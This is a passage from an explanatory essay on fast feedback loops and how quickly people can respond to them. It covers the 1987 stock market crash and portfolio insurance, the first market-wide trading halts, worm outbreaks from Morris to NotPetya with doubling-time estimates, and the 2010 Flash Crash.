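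The effect on prices depends on liquidity. Suppose bad news lowers the market by 5%, and every $2.4 billion of sales lowers it by another 1%. The insurers sell $6 billion, which lowers the market by 2.5%. They respond to that fall by selling $3 billion, which lowers it by 1.25%. Each further fall is half the size of the last, and the total comes to 10%.

In general, each fall is *g* times the last, where

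*g* = sales required by a 1% fall / sales that cause a 1% fall

and the total is the original fall divided by (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is less than 1. The table shows the total fall for three invented levels of liquidity, adding the percentages for simplicity.

| Sales that cause a 1% fall | *g* | Bad news | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion | 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 10% |
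| $1.5 billion | 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 12.2% | 14.8% | 25% |
| $1.0 billion | 1.2 | 5% | 11% | 18.2% | 26.8% | No limit until the insurers run out of stocks |

The formula doesn't include the length of a round, so the same strategy could produce runaway feedback over months. But time does affect liquidity. The Task Force noted that investors who look for bargains need time to gather information before they will buy. If each round takes a month, they can join in and *g* stays low. If it takes minutes, the only buyers are the traders already there, and their money runs out. In this example, speed weakens the market's ability to absorb the feedback.

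### What the Brady Commission found

Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply.

On Monday a few firms did much of the programmed selling. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, nearly a tenth of all sales on the New York Stock Exchange. In the futures market, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40% of the volume excluding floor traders, and three of them sold $2.8 billion of that.

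The exchange's machinery could not keep up with the orders. Investors entered orders for 396 million shares in its electronic system, DOT, and at times these orders overwhelmed the printers that delivered them to the trading floor. Many orders went through at prices very different from those the investors had seen.

Outdated prices also did damage. Many stocks did not open for trading in the first hour, so the index still used Friday's prices for them, which made futures look extremely cheap compared with stocks. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between the two, placed orders to sell stocks and then got much lower prices than they expected. Like Wiener's factory owner, they were acting on outdated information.

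Arbitrage also linked the two markets. When insurers pushed down futures in Chicago, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold stocks in New York, so the selling spread. After about 2 p.m., delays in DOT largely cut this link. The futures market lost the arbitrageurs as buyers and plunged, the low futures prices frightened off people who might have bought stocks, and the Dow fell almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. Cutting the link seems to have deepened the fall, though the link looks like tight coupling and Perrow's theory might suggest that cutting it would help.

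Yet on Tuesday, the Dow rose 125 points in the 45 minutes after the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, and lost almost 100 in the half hour after trading resumed. The Task Force concluded that stocks, futures and options were really one market and needed common rules.

### Did the programs cause the crash?

The main objection to blaming programs is that stock markets also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used them. Before New York opened on Monday, Tokyo had fallen 2.5% and London was down 10%. Both then fell almost 15% overnight. Critics took this as a sign of a worldwide cause, such as overpriced stocks.

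The Task Force thought it predictable that other markets would follow New York, which had been falling since Wednesday. Some American fund managers had sold in London on Monday morning to get ahead of the selling at home. This helps explain the timing of the falls abroad, but if investors there could sell so heavily without programs, Americans could have done the same.

The insurers' share of the selling can also be read both ways. They sold roughly $6 billion on Monday, about 15% of all sales of stocks and futures. Other people sold the rest, although some of them sold because they expected the insurers to sell.

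The Task Force's minute-by-minute charts show heavy selling by portfolio insurers during many of the steepest falls. But portfolio insurers sell because prices fall, so their selling would coincide with the falls even if it had little effect on prices. There is fairly good evidence that portfolio insurance made the American crash worse, but much weaker evidence that the crash would not have happened without it.

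### The first market-wide halts

The Task Force recommended circuit breakers, including trading halts coordinated across stocks, futures and options. A halt would let firms settle their debts and check that their trading partners were solvent. It would also give buyers time to notice low prices and respond. Investors who knew that trading could stop would be less likely to rely on strategies that assumed they could always sell, an assumption the Task Force called an "illusion of liquidity".

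A trading halt traps people who want to sell. The Task Force replied that halts were inevitable, since jammed systems and unanswered telephones had already stopped much of the trading in October, and that planned halts would be better. Culp, a policy analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that the Task Force's proposals would backfire. In March 1988 the White House called for "further, closely coordinated work" on the findings, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988).

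In October 1988 the New York Stock Exchange introduced the first market-wide trading halts, with matching halts in the futures markets. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. Because these thresholds were set in advance, nobody had to decide during a panic whether to close the market. The halts also added slack, so they are a remedy under either explanation of the crash.

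Under these rules, trading on 19 October 1987 would have stopped before 2 p.m. Whether that would have calmed people is uncertain. In the roughly two hours before 2 p.m., the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, and the last 100 points of the fall came after reports that the exchange might close. With a published limit, investors don't have to guess when trading will stop, but they still have a reason to sell before it does.

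## 1988 to 2017: computer worms that spread faster than defenders could act

A few weeks after the stock market introduced trading halts, a worm began spreading across the Internet. Worms create a different feedback loop, in which every infected computer starts looking for others to infect. The cause of a worm outbreak is clear, whereas economists still argue about how much of the 1987 crash trading programs caused. From 2001 onwards, researchers could also time both the spread of worms and the human response.

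### The Morris worm, 1988

At about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began running on a machine at Cornell University. It reached thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). It got in through flaws in a mail program and a utility for looking up users. It also guessed passwords, using a list of 432 words and then a dictionary, and tried each password it cracked on other machines where the same person had an account.

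Most of the harm came from overloading. The program checked for existing copies on the same machine, but one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running indefinitely. Computers filled up with copies until they could do little else.

Staff at Stanford noticed the worm at about 9 p.m. By 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the worm's release, a group at Berkeley had published interim steps to stop it. Getting this advice to people took much longer, because defenders relied on the network that the worm was clogging. One warning, posted at 3.34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm, took more than 24 hours to get through. At Purdue University, Spafford found the machines so overloaded that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed that a hardware fault had come back and asked for a restart. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect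 themselves, which also kept them from receiving the instructions for stopping the worm.

The first repair covered only the mail program. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for 12 hours that this was not enough, but nobody had announced it, and the worm reinfected repaired machines at Purdue. Berkeley sent out the final set of patches (updates that repair a flaw) 48 hours after the worm's release. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account by the MIT team that analysed the worm, still judges that those involved acted swiftly and effectively. That seems fair. The defenders took a few hours to notice the worm and a night to understand it, and they spent much of the remaining time telling each other what they knew. In Perrow's terms, the defence was tightly coupled to the attack, because the defenders had no good substitute for the network.

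Before the end of the year, DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded the first computer emergency response team, a permanent group at Carnegie Mellon University that would coordinate such responses. The team could help defenders find each other faster, but thousands of separate owners still had to install the repairs.

### Code Red, 2001

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published details of a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch eight days later, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*. On 12 July a worm began to exploit the flaw. Each infected machine generated a list of random Internet addresses and tried to infect the machines it found there. But every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so they all generated the same list. New copies mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already tried,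 and the worm spread slowly.

On 19 July a second version appeared with almost the same code, except that each copy started from a different value. It infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 a minute. It stopped at midnight, Universal Time, because its author had programmed it to.

The two versions come close to a controlled experiment. They attacked the same flaw a week apart with nearly identical code, but in the second version new copies found new victims, which completed the positive feedback loop. The rival view is stronger here, since the epidemic came from a change in feedback and not from faster probing.

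The world was also lucky that the worm's planned attack on the White House website was easy to sidestep. Moore and Shannon (2001) explained in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that this was because the attack used a fixed numerical address. They also noted that the worm had infected Microsoft's own update site and that many machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

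Owners were slow to patch their machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown checked a random 10,000 of the affected addresses each day from 24 July. Despite heavy news coverage and a forecast that the worm would restart on 1 August, the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day. The patched share doubled, from 32% to 64%, only after the worm restarted. Many of the machines belonged to home users and small businesses. The number of active infections also rose and fell with the working day, so the researchers suspected that many were desktop computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

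### Counting doublings

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red's spread with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for diseases:

*a*′ = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The factor (1 − *a*) is the share still uninfected. As it shrinks, copies waste more of their probes on machines that already have the worm. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

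*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *h*)))

where *h* is the moment at which half the machines have the worm. Early on, the number of infections doubles every 0.69/*K* hours. A worm that starts from one machine reaches half of its targets at about the time when unchecked doubling would have reached all of them. So the time to the halfway point is the number of doublings from one machine to the whole population, multiplied by the doubling time.

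Growing from one machine to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings. Staniford and colleagues' best fit for Code Red was *K* = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown preferred 1.6, or 26 minutes. At these rates, the worm should have infected half of those machines after seven or eight hours. It took off at about 10:00 Universal Time, and the two fitted curves put the halfway point between 16:00 and 17:00. That is about an hour sooner than the estimate, probably because the worm had already infected more than one machine by 10:00.

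Later papers give Code Red's doubling time as about 37 minutes, which would put the halfway point more than 11 hours after the start, much too late. The figure is probably a mistake. When *K* is 1.6 per hour, 37 minutes is 1/*K*, the time infections take to grow 2.7-fold rather than double.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, *K* has a simple formula:

*K* = probes per hour × vulnerable machines / 4.3 billion

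The last number is the count of possible Internet addresses at the time. At six probes a second, Code Red's *K* comes to 1.8, but at the 11 probes a second that Moore, Shannon and Brown observed, it would be 3.3, so such estimates are rough. By this formula, patching slows a worm even if its code stays the same. When Code Red restarted on 1 August, *K* was about 0.7 and the doubling time about an hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that more than half of the vulnerable machines were no longer open to infection, though the daily survey found only about a third patched by then.

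### Forecasts of faster worms

Staniford and colleagues then worked out how fast a worm could spread. An outbreak is slowest at the start, when there are few copies. An attacker could skip this stage by preparing a hit list of 10,000 to 50,000 machines that are probably vulnerable. Copies could also avoid probing the same addresses by all following one shuffled list, and jumping to a new place in it when they reached a machine that was already infected. In a simulation with 300,000 targets, a worm that used both techniques and sent 100 probes a second reached nearly all of them in about 15 minutes. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame.

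A flash worm would carry a list of essentially all its targets. Each copy would infect ten machines and give each one a tenth of its remaining list. Reaching three million servers would take only seven rounds of infection, which Staniford and colleagues estimated would take less than 30 seconds in total. In 2004, they and David Moore found that a flash worm could spread much faster. In their simulation, quoted in Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms*, the worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds.

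Their 2002 paper also described a slower worm that could be harder to stop. This "contagion" worm would wait for ordinary connections and spread through them without scanning for victims, leaving almost nothing unusual to notice. In November 2001, the users of one file-sharing network at a single university exchanged data with 9 million different addresses. A worm hidden in that traffic could have reached about 9 million machines within a month. A month is plenty of time to respond, but only if someone knows about the worm, and Wiener's factory owner had the same problem.

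### Slammer, 2003

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software and began to spread just before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

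*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains Slammer's speed by comparing it with Code Red. Code Red had to open a connection before it could send anything, much as a phone caller has to wait for someone to pick up before speaking. Most of the random addresses it tried did not respond, so each of its roughly 100 parallel threads spent nearly all its time waiting.

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth of Code Red's size, and the flaw let that packet take over a machine on arrival. The sender needed no reply, so it could go straight on to the next address, limited only by the capacity of its Internet connection. The average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second during the early growth, and the fastest that the researchers observed sent 26,000. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by the same team, including Weaver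 and Staniford, puts Code Red at about six probes a second.

With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 targets, the formula for *K* gives Slammer a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the published 8.5. The published figure may contain the same error as Code Red's 37 minutes, because the researchers estimated that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, which implies doubling every 6 seconds. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, so at 8.5 seconds each, Slammer should have reached half its targets in about 2.3 minutes.

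After that the simple model fails, because the copies were competing for the same network capacity. Total probing levelled off after about three minutes at 55 million probes a second. At that rate, random probing takes about three more minutes to reach 90% of all addresses, so the ten-minute figure for the whole outbreak looks sound.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights, and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Many network operators began blocking its packets within an hour. According to the slides, the substantial response came two or three hours after the start, when it was still Friday night in the United States. By either account, the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Blocking relieved the congestion that was causing the harm but did not limit the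 spread. By the slides' estimate, defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to do that.

Slammer did this without a hit list or any of the other refinements that Staniford and colleagues had imagined. Two weeks later, Bradner (2003) wrote in a column that even these researchers had been too conservative.

### The 1.44 rule and the worms

As the section on Wiener showed, steering fails to correct a growing error once the delay reaches 1.44 doubling times. With the published doubling times, that limit is 53 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer. If the published figures are instead values of 1/*K*, which equals 1.44 doubling times, they are the limits themselves. Defenders were too slow either way, taking hours to identify Code Red and about an hour to start blocking Slammer.

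The comparison is loose because the rule covers only steering, while a filter that blocks the worm everywhere is a shutdown. A worm also runs out of targets, so its growth slows without any correction.

The rule fits one defence almost exactly. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated two ways to contain a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 targets and 10 probes a second. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine that defenders know to be infected. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains the worm's code. In the most favourable version, every computer on the Internet took part and received warnings at the same moment. The researchers called a defence fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of the targets after 24 hours.

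Blacklisting passed this test only if defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. The simulated worm has a *K* of 3 per hour, so an infected machine initially infects one other every 20 minutes on average. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the outbreak keeps growing even though they eventually block every infected machine.

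Defenders using content filtering had up to two hours to act. One sample of the worm is enough to protect everybody, so each minute of delay adds only the infections that happen in that minute.

### How fast containment would have to be

Faster worms shorten these times. At 100 probes a second, limiting infections to 10% of targets required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer targets than the simulated worm but probed much faster, and by the formula for *K* it was equivalent to the simulated worm sending about 830 probes a second. Content filters would therefore have had to be running across the whole Internet within two or three minutes, but people needed about an hour to put up the first ones.

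In some of the simulations, a quicker response made no difference. When only the 100 largest Internet providers filtered traffic, they covered nearly all the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm sending 100 probes a second still infected at least 18% of its targets, even when the filters came on in under a second, because it got through on the few uncovered routes and kept spreading. In another test, three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic against the slower, Code Red-like worm with a two-hour reaction time, and it still infected more than a quarter of its targets.

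*Internet Quarantine* concludes that containment has to be automatic, and the Slammer researchers agreed. Matthew Williamson of HP Laboratories proposed slowing computers down with a pre-authorised limit on how quickly each one may contact machines it has not contacted before. If everyone adopted the limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, and most ordinary users would hardly notice. The growth would still be exponential, however. If Slammer had doubled every 85 seconds, it would have reached half its targets in about 23 minutes, which is still too fast for people to stop by hand.

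### Witty, 2004

The Witty worm attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and the two companies announced it on 18 March along with corrected software. The worm began to spread the next evening (Shannon and Moore, 2004, *The Spread of the Witty Worm*). It infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. It also overwrote random parts of their hard disks, and many of the machines crashed for good as a result.

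The outbreak infected 110 machines in the first 10 seconds and 160 after 30. Random probing could not have found so many so soon, so Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker either had a hit list or already controlled a set of machines. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes this, arguing that the first random packets hit US military computers that were monitoring large blocks of addresses, and that the worm then spread between them over very fast links.

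Whatever the explanation, starting from 160 machines instead of one saved the worm about half an hour. At the average of 970 packets a second that Shannon and Moore measured during the peak, infections doubled about every 4.3 minutes. With 160 machines infected at the start, the logistic model predicts that half the vulnerable machines would be infected after 27 minutes, which fits an outbreak that levelled off at 45 minutes.

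Witty spread more slowly than Slammer, but its victims had only one day to install the corrected version, far less time than Slammer's victims had. They were also unusually careful users, since they were all running security software. Shannon and Moore concluded that the practice of relying on users to install patches "has failed spectacularly".

### Old patches and identical software

Witty's victims could hardly have acted in time, but Slammer's could have. In the summer of 2002, about six months before the outbreak, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited. Defenders had less than a minute to respond once the worm began spreading, but its speed had little to do with their failure to install the patch beforehand. Code Red's victims had had more than three weeks to install a patch.

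To spread quickly, a worm also needs a fair chance of finding a vulnerable machine with each random probe. That chance was high enough because tens of thousands of organisations ran the same program with the same flaw. Slammer spread more than 100 times faster than Code Red, but Code Red infected nearly five times as many machines because more machines were vulnerable to it.

These facts strongly suggest that the damage depended on the number of unpatched machines, but the formula for *K* shows that speed was still a problem. The table estimates what would have happened to Slammer if more owners had installed the patch, using the 8.5-second doubling time and ignoring network congestion.

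| Extra machines patched | Targets left | Doubling time | Time to infect half the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| 50% | 37,500 | 17 seconds | 4.3 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 97% | 2,250 | 4.7 minutes | 53 minutes |

Patching half the vulnerable machines would have halved the number Slammer infected, but it would have given defenders only two more minutes to respond. Defenders needed about an hour to put up filters, and owners would have had to patch about 97% of the machines to slow the worm that much. Even after the publicity around Code Red, an earlier worm, owners patched only 64% of the machines vulnerable to it.

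Speed largely determined whether anyone could interrupt the outbreak once it had begun, and the number of identical, unpatched machines determined how many it could reach. In 2001, network operators had several hours to respond to Code Red and blocked it by hand. According to *Internet Quarantine*, this protected some networks but did not halt the worm. It then took 16 days for most owners to remove the flaw from their machines.

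### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry repeated the pattern 14 years after Slammer. The worm, which encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, began to spread on 12 May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

WannaCry stopped spreading widely the same day because a security researcher registered a web address, not because of filters or patches. Each new copy of the worm first tried to contact that address, which nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, who is British, saw the address in the code and registered it, a routine way to track an outbreak. New copies then got an answer and quit, though Hutchins learned only afterwards that he had stopped the worm. He had needed no one's approval and had acted before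 he understood the problem, so diagnosis and approval, two usual parts of response time, caused almost no delay. He was also lucky, since registering the address worked only because the worm's creators had left the check in. Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so it entered companies through software they trusted. It could use the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected login details from the memory of each infected machine and used them, with Windows' own administration tools, to log in to others. If an administrator had recently used one unpatched computer, the worm could often take over fully patched ones across the company. The Morris worm had exploited reused passwords and trusted logins in much the same way in 1988.

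Patching alone could not prevent this, because the weakness lay in how companies had connected their machines. An administrator account that works everywhere is convenient, but it leaves nothing to slow a worm's spread from one infected computer to the rest. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The worm also wiped all but one of the company's many synchronised copies of the directory that controls who can log in to what. The surviving copy was in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived.

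## 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

By 2010, the first of the market-wide trading halts that American exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash was set to trigger when the Dow fell 10%. On the afternoon of 6 May the Dow fell about 1,000 points, to roughly 9% below the previous day's close, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). It regained most of the afternoon's losses within about 15 minutes. The market-wide halt never took effect, but a five-second halt stopped trading in a single futures contract in Chicago.

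The staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in a report dated 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary. Much of the account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the CME exchange in Chicago. One contract was worth about $55,000. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, trades on stock exchanges like an ordinary share.

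### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Traders were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. Reuters later identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Fortune (2015). The company's program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of this size before, but it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the company sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

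High-frequency traders were probably the first buyers, and they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. Some long-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who sold SPY or the underlying shares at the same time and so passed the selling on to the stock market. High-frequency traders rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, competing with the fund's program for the same buyers. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

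The high-frequency traders then began trading largely with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators' staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. Orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

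At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

### A selling rule that speeds up

The 9% rule was reasonable in principle, because a seller can usually sell more in a busy market without moving the price. But a market can also be busy because the same contracts keep changing hands, in which case heavy trading doesn't mean there are many buyers.

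Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own, so the program sells 900 in the next minute. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 the minute after. If the buyers are high-frequency traders who pass the contracts around, each contract might change hands six times within the minute, counting the original sale. The program's 900 sales then add 5,400 to the volume, and it sells 1,386 the minute after. The table shows the program's sales per minute.

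| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 | Settles at 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 | Settles at 1,957 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,055 | 5,280 | Keeps growing |

If each contract changes hands *h* times, every contract sold leads to 0.09 × *h* more sales a minute later. If *h* is more than about 11, that figure is above 1 and the selling grows every minute. The same arithmetic applies to portfolio insurance in 1987, except that the 2010 program responded to volume instead of price.

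According to CME Group, traders exchanged 73,880 E-minis between 2:30 and 2:35, and 247,653 between 2:40 and 2:45. Nine per cent of those volumes is about 1,300 contracts a minute in the first period and 4,500 in the second. At the pace of the earlier five-hour sale, the fund would have sold fewer than 250 a minute throughout.

The program caused only part of this increase, since other investors were also selling and falling prices themselves lead to more trading. But it responded to the extra volume whatever the cause. When falling prices made other people trade more, the program sold more, which pushed prices down further. The rule therefore created a positive feedback loop through prices, even though it didn't take price into account.

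### The five-second pause

The pause worked because people had written its rule beforehand. They had designed it for a different feedback loop, in which each executed stop order (an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level) can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the exchange's safeguard. If stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%, trading stops for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction like the one at the start of each trading day then sets a new price.

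An official who noticed the fall would have had to rule out a data error and get permission to stop one of the world's busiest futures markets, which would surely have taken minutes. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, the price fell by almost three times the safeguard's limit. The exchange had set the threshold, the length of the pause and the way to reopen in advance, so nobody had to understand the fall or authorise a response that afternoon. The market-wide halt was also authorised in advance, but it depended on how far the Dow had fallen since the previous day, and the Dow didn't fall quite far enough.

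It is harder to show that the pause caused the recovery. The best evidence is that the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while the price was falling, and the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, while it was rising. The program followed the same rule throughout, so the difference lay in how other traders behaved. The regulators' staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for trading programs. Before it, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq stock exchange were responding to price changes in Chicago within 7 or 8 milliseconds.

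That last measurement comes from *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), who doubt that the pause alone brought about the recovery. Prices in Chicago and on the stock exchanges stayed out of line with each other for about eight minutes afterwards. The researchers also found that the public record of SPY trades began to run late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, late trades began to be labelled as delayed, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders who had taken old prices for current ones might have pulled out of the market and then come back once they saw the label. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the regulators' staffs did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash. The pause and the labels came so close together that a single event can't show which mattered more.

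### The second wave

As the E-mini recovered, many individual shares were still falling. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. At about 2:45 many of these systems stopped at the same time.

The people in charge then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and how much risk their firms could take. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A few firms switched to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many firms offered to buy less, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

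Orders to sell kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors. Some shares had no real buyers left, so these orders went through at stub quotes, placeholder prices that firms post only because they must always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within minutes. Some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price.

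The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, so the harm to these investors was reversible, but the exchanges did not cancel sales made at 55% below the earlier price.

The New York Stock Exchange also restricted trading in individual shares, which may have made the crash worse. It restricted Accenture at 2:46:10, but other exchanges stayed open, and orders moved to places that probably had fewer buyers. Accenture reached one cent at 2:47:54. The household goods company Procter & Gamble also hit its low after the New York exchange had restricted it. But the manufacturer 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange restricted it, so the restriction can't explain that fall. During the Chicago pause, orders couldn't move elsewhere in the same way, because the E-mini traded only there.

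Each firm's decision to stop trading was reasonable, but together these decisions removed most of the buyers. The speed gap prolonged the harm after the programs had stopped, because the people who had to take over needed several minutes to understand the situation. By about 3:00 p.m. most shares were back at normal prices.

### How much did the fund's sale matter?

CME, which owned the futures market, objected to how much the staffs' report emphasized the fund's sale. In a statement the day after the report, CME Group (2010) said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and the fund had sold more than half of them as prices rose. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales.

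The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but the staffs' own figures support the point about timing. The 5% figure is less persuasive because some of the other sellers were reselling contracts that had come from the fund, which made the fund's share look smaller.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, some long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net, while others bought only about 50,000. The fund's program made about 35,000 of the sales, so without it purchases would have slightly exceeded sales. Some of the buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen, so a crash might still have happened without the program. But the program's sales were large compared with the buying available at the time.

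Size alone doesn't explain the fall either. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) used about 400,000 trades in individual shares to estimate how much a large sale moves prices. They applied the result to the whole stock market by assuming that trading works the same way everywhere but runs faster in busier markets. Their formula predicts that the fund's sale would lower prices by 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%. They estimate that sales this large should happen several times a year, and suggest that these rarely cause a crash because sellers spread them over a longer time.

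Kyle and Obizhaeva also studied a similar crash that came three days after the great crash of 1987. Large sell orders arrived as futures trading opened, and the press named the investor George Soros as the seller. Prices fell 22%, compared with a predicted 6%, and recovered within minutes. This was long before high-frequency trading, so a seller can cause a flash crash without it by selling faster than buyers can arrive.

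### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently in the crash. They used the exchange's record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading patterns. They classified accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much as intermediaries, and called the 16 busiest of these high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. They chose both groups using trading from the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the classification.

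They then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, both on ordinary days and during the crash. Market makers usually bought as prices fell, but their pattern changed in the crash, when they kept what they had bought until after the pause.

High-frequency traders did what they always do during the crash, but that included selling as prices fell, which does little damage when there are plenty of buyers and can do a lot when there are almost none. An earlier version of the same study, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version avoids claims about cause because holdings and prices affect each other.

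The study also shows that these firms could absorb little of the selling. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, while long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who were probably arbitrageurs absorbed most of the difference.

### Broken links between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen think the arbitrageurs were the weak point. If arbitrageurs stop trading, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers there, as happened in 1987 when order delays cut the link between New York and Chicago.

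As Aldrich and colleagues report, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the order book at 25-millisecond intervals, along with the fund's own trading data. They found that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27 and did not fully return until 2:53:33. The gap between the two prices exceeded 1% at its widest. Yueshen, who calls the fund a victim of the crash, writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at these low prices.

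Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, found similar gaps in the 31 shares that fell furthest. Prices on different exchanges drifted apart shortly before each share crashed, so he suggests investors could use such gaps as a warning. For the E-mini, the warning would have come about a minute before the low, which is enough time for a program to react but hardly enough for a person.

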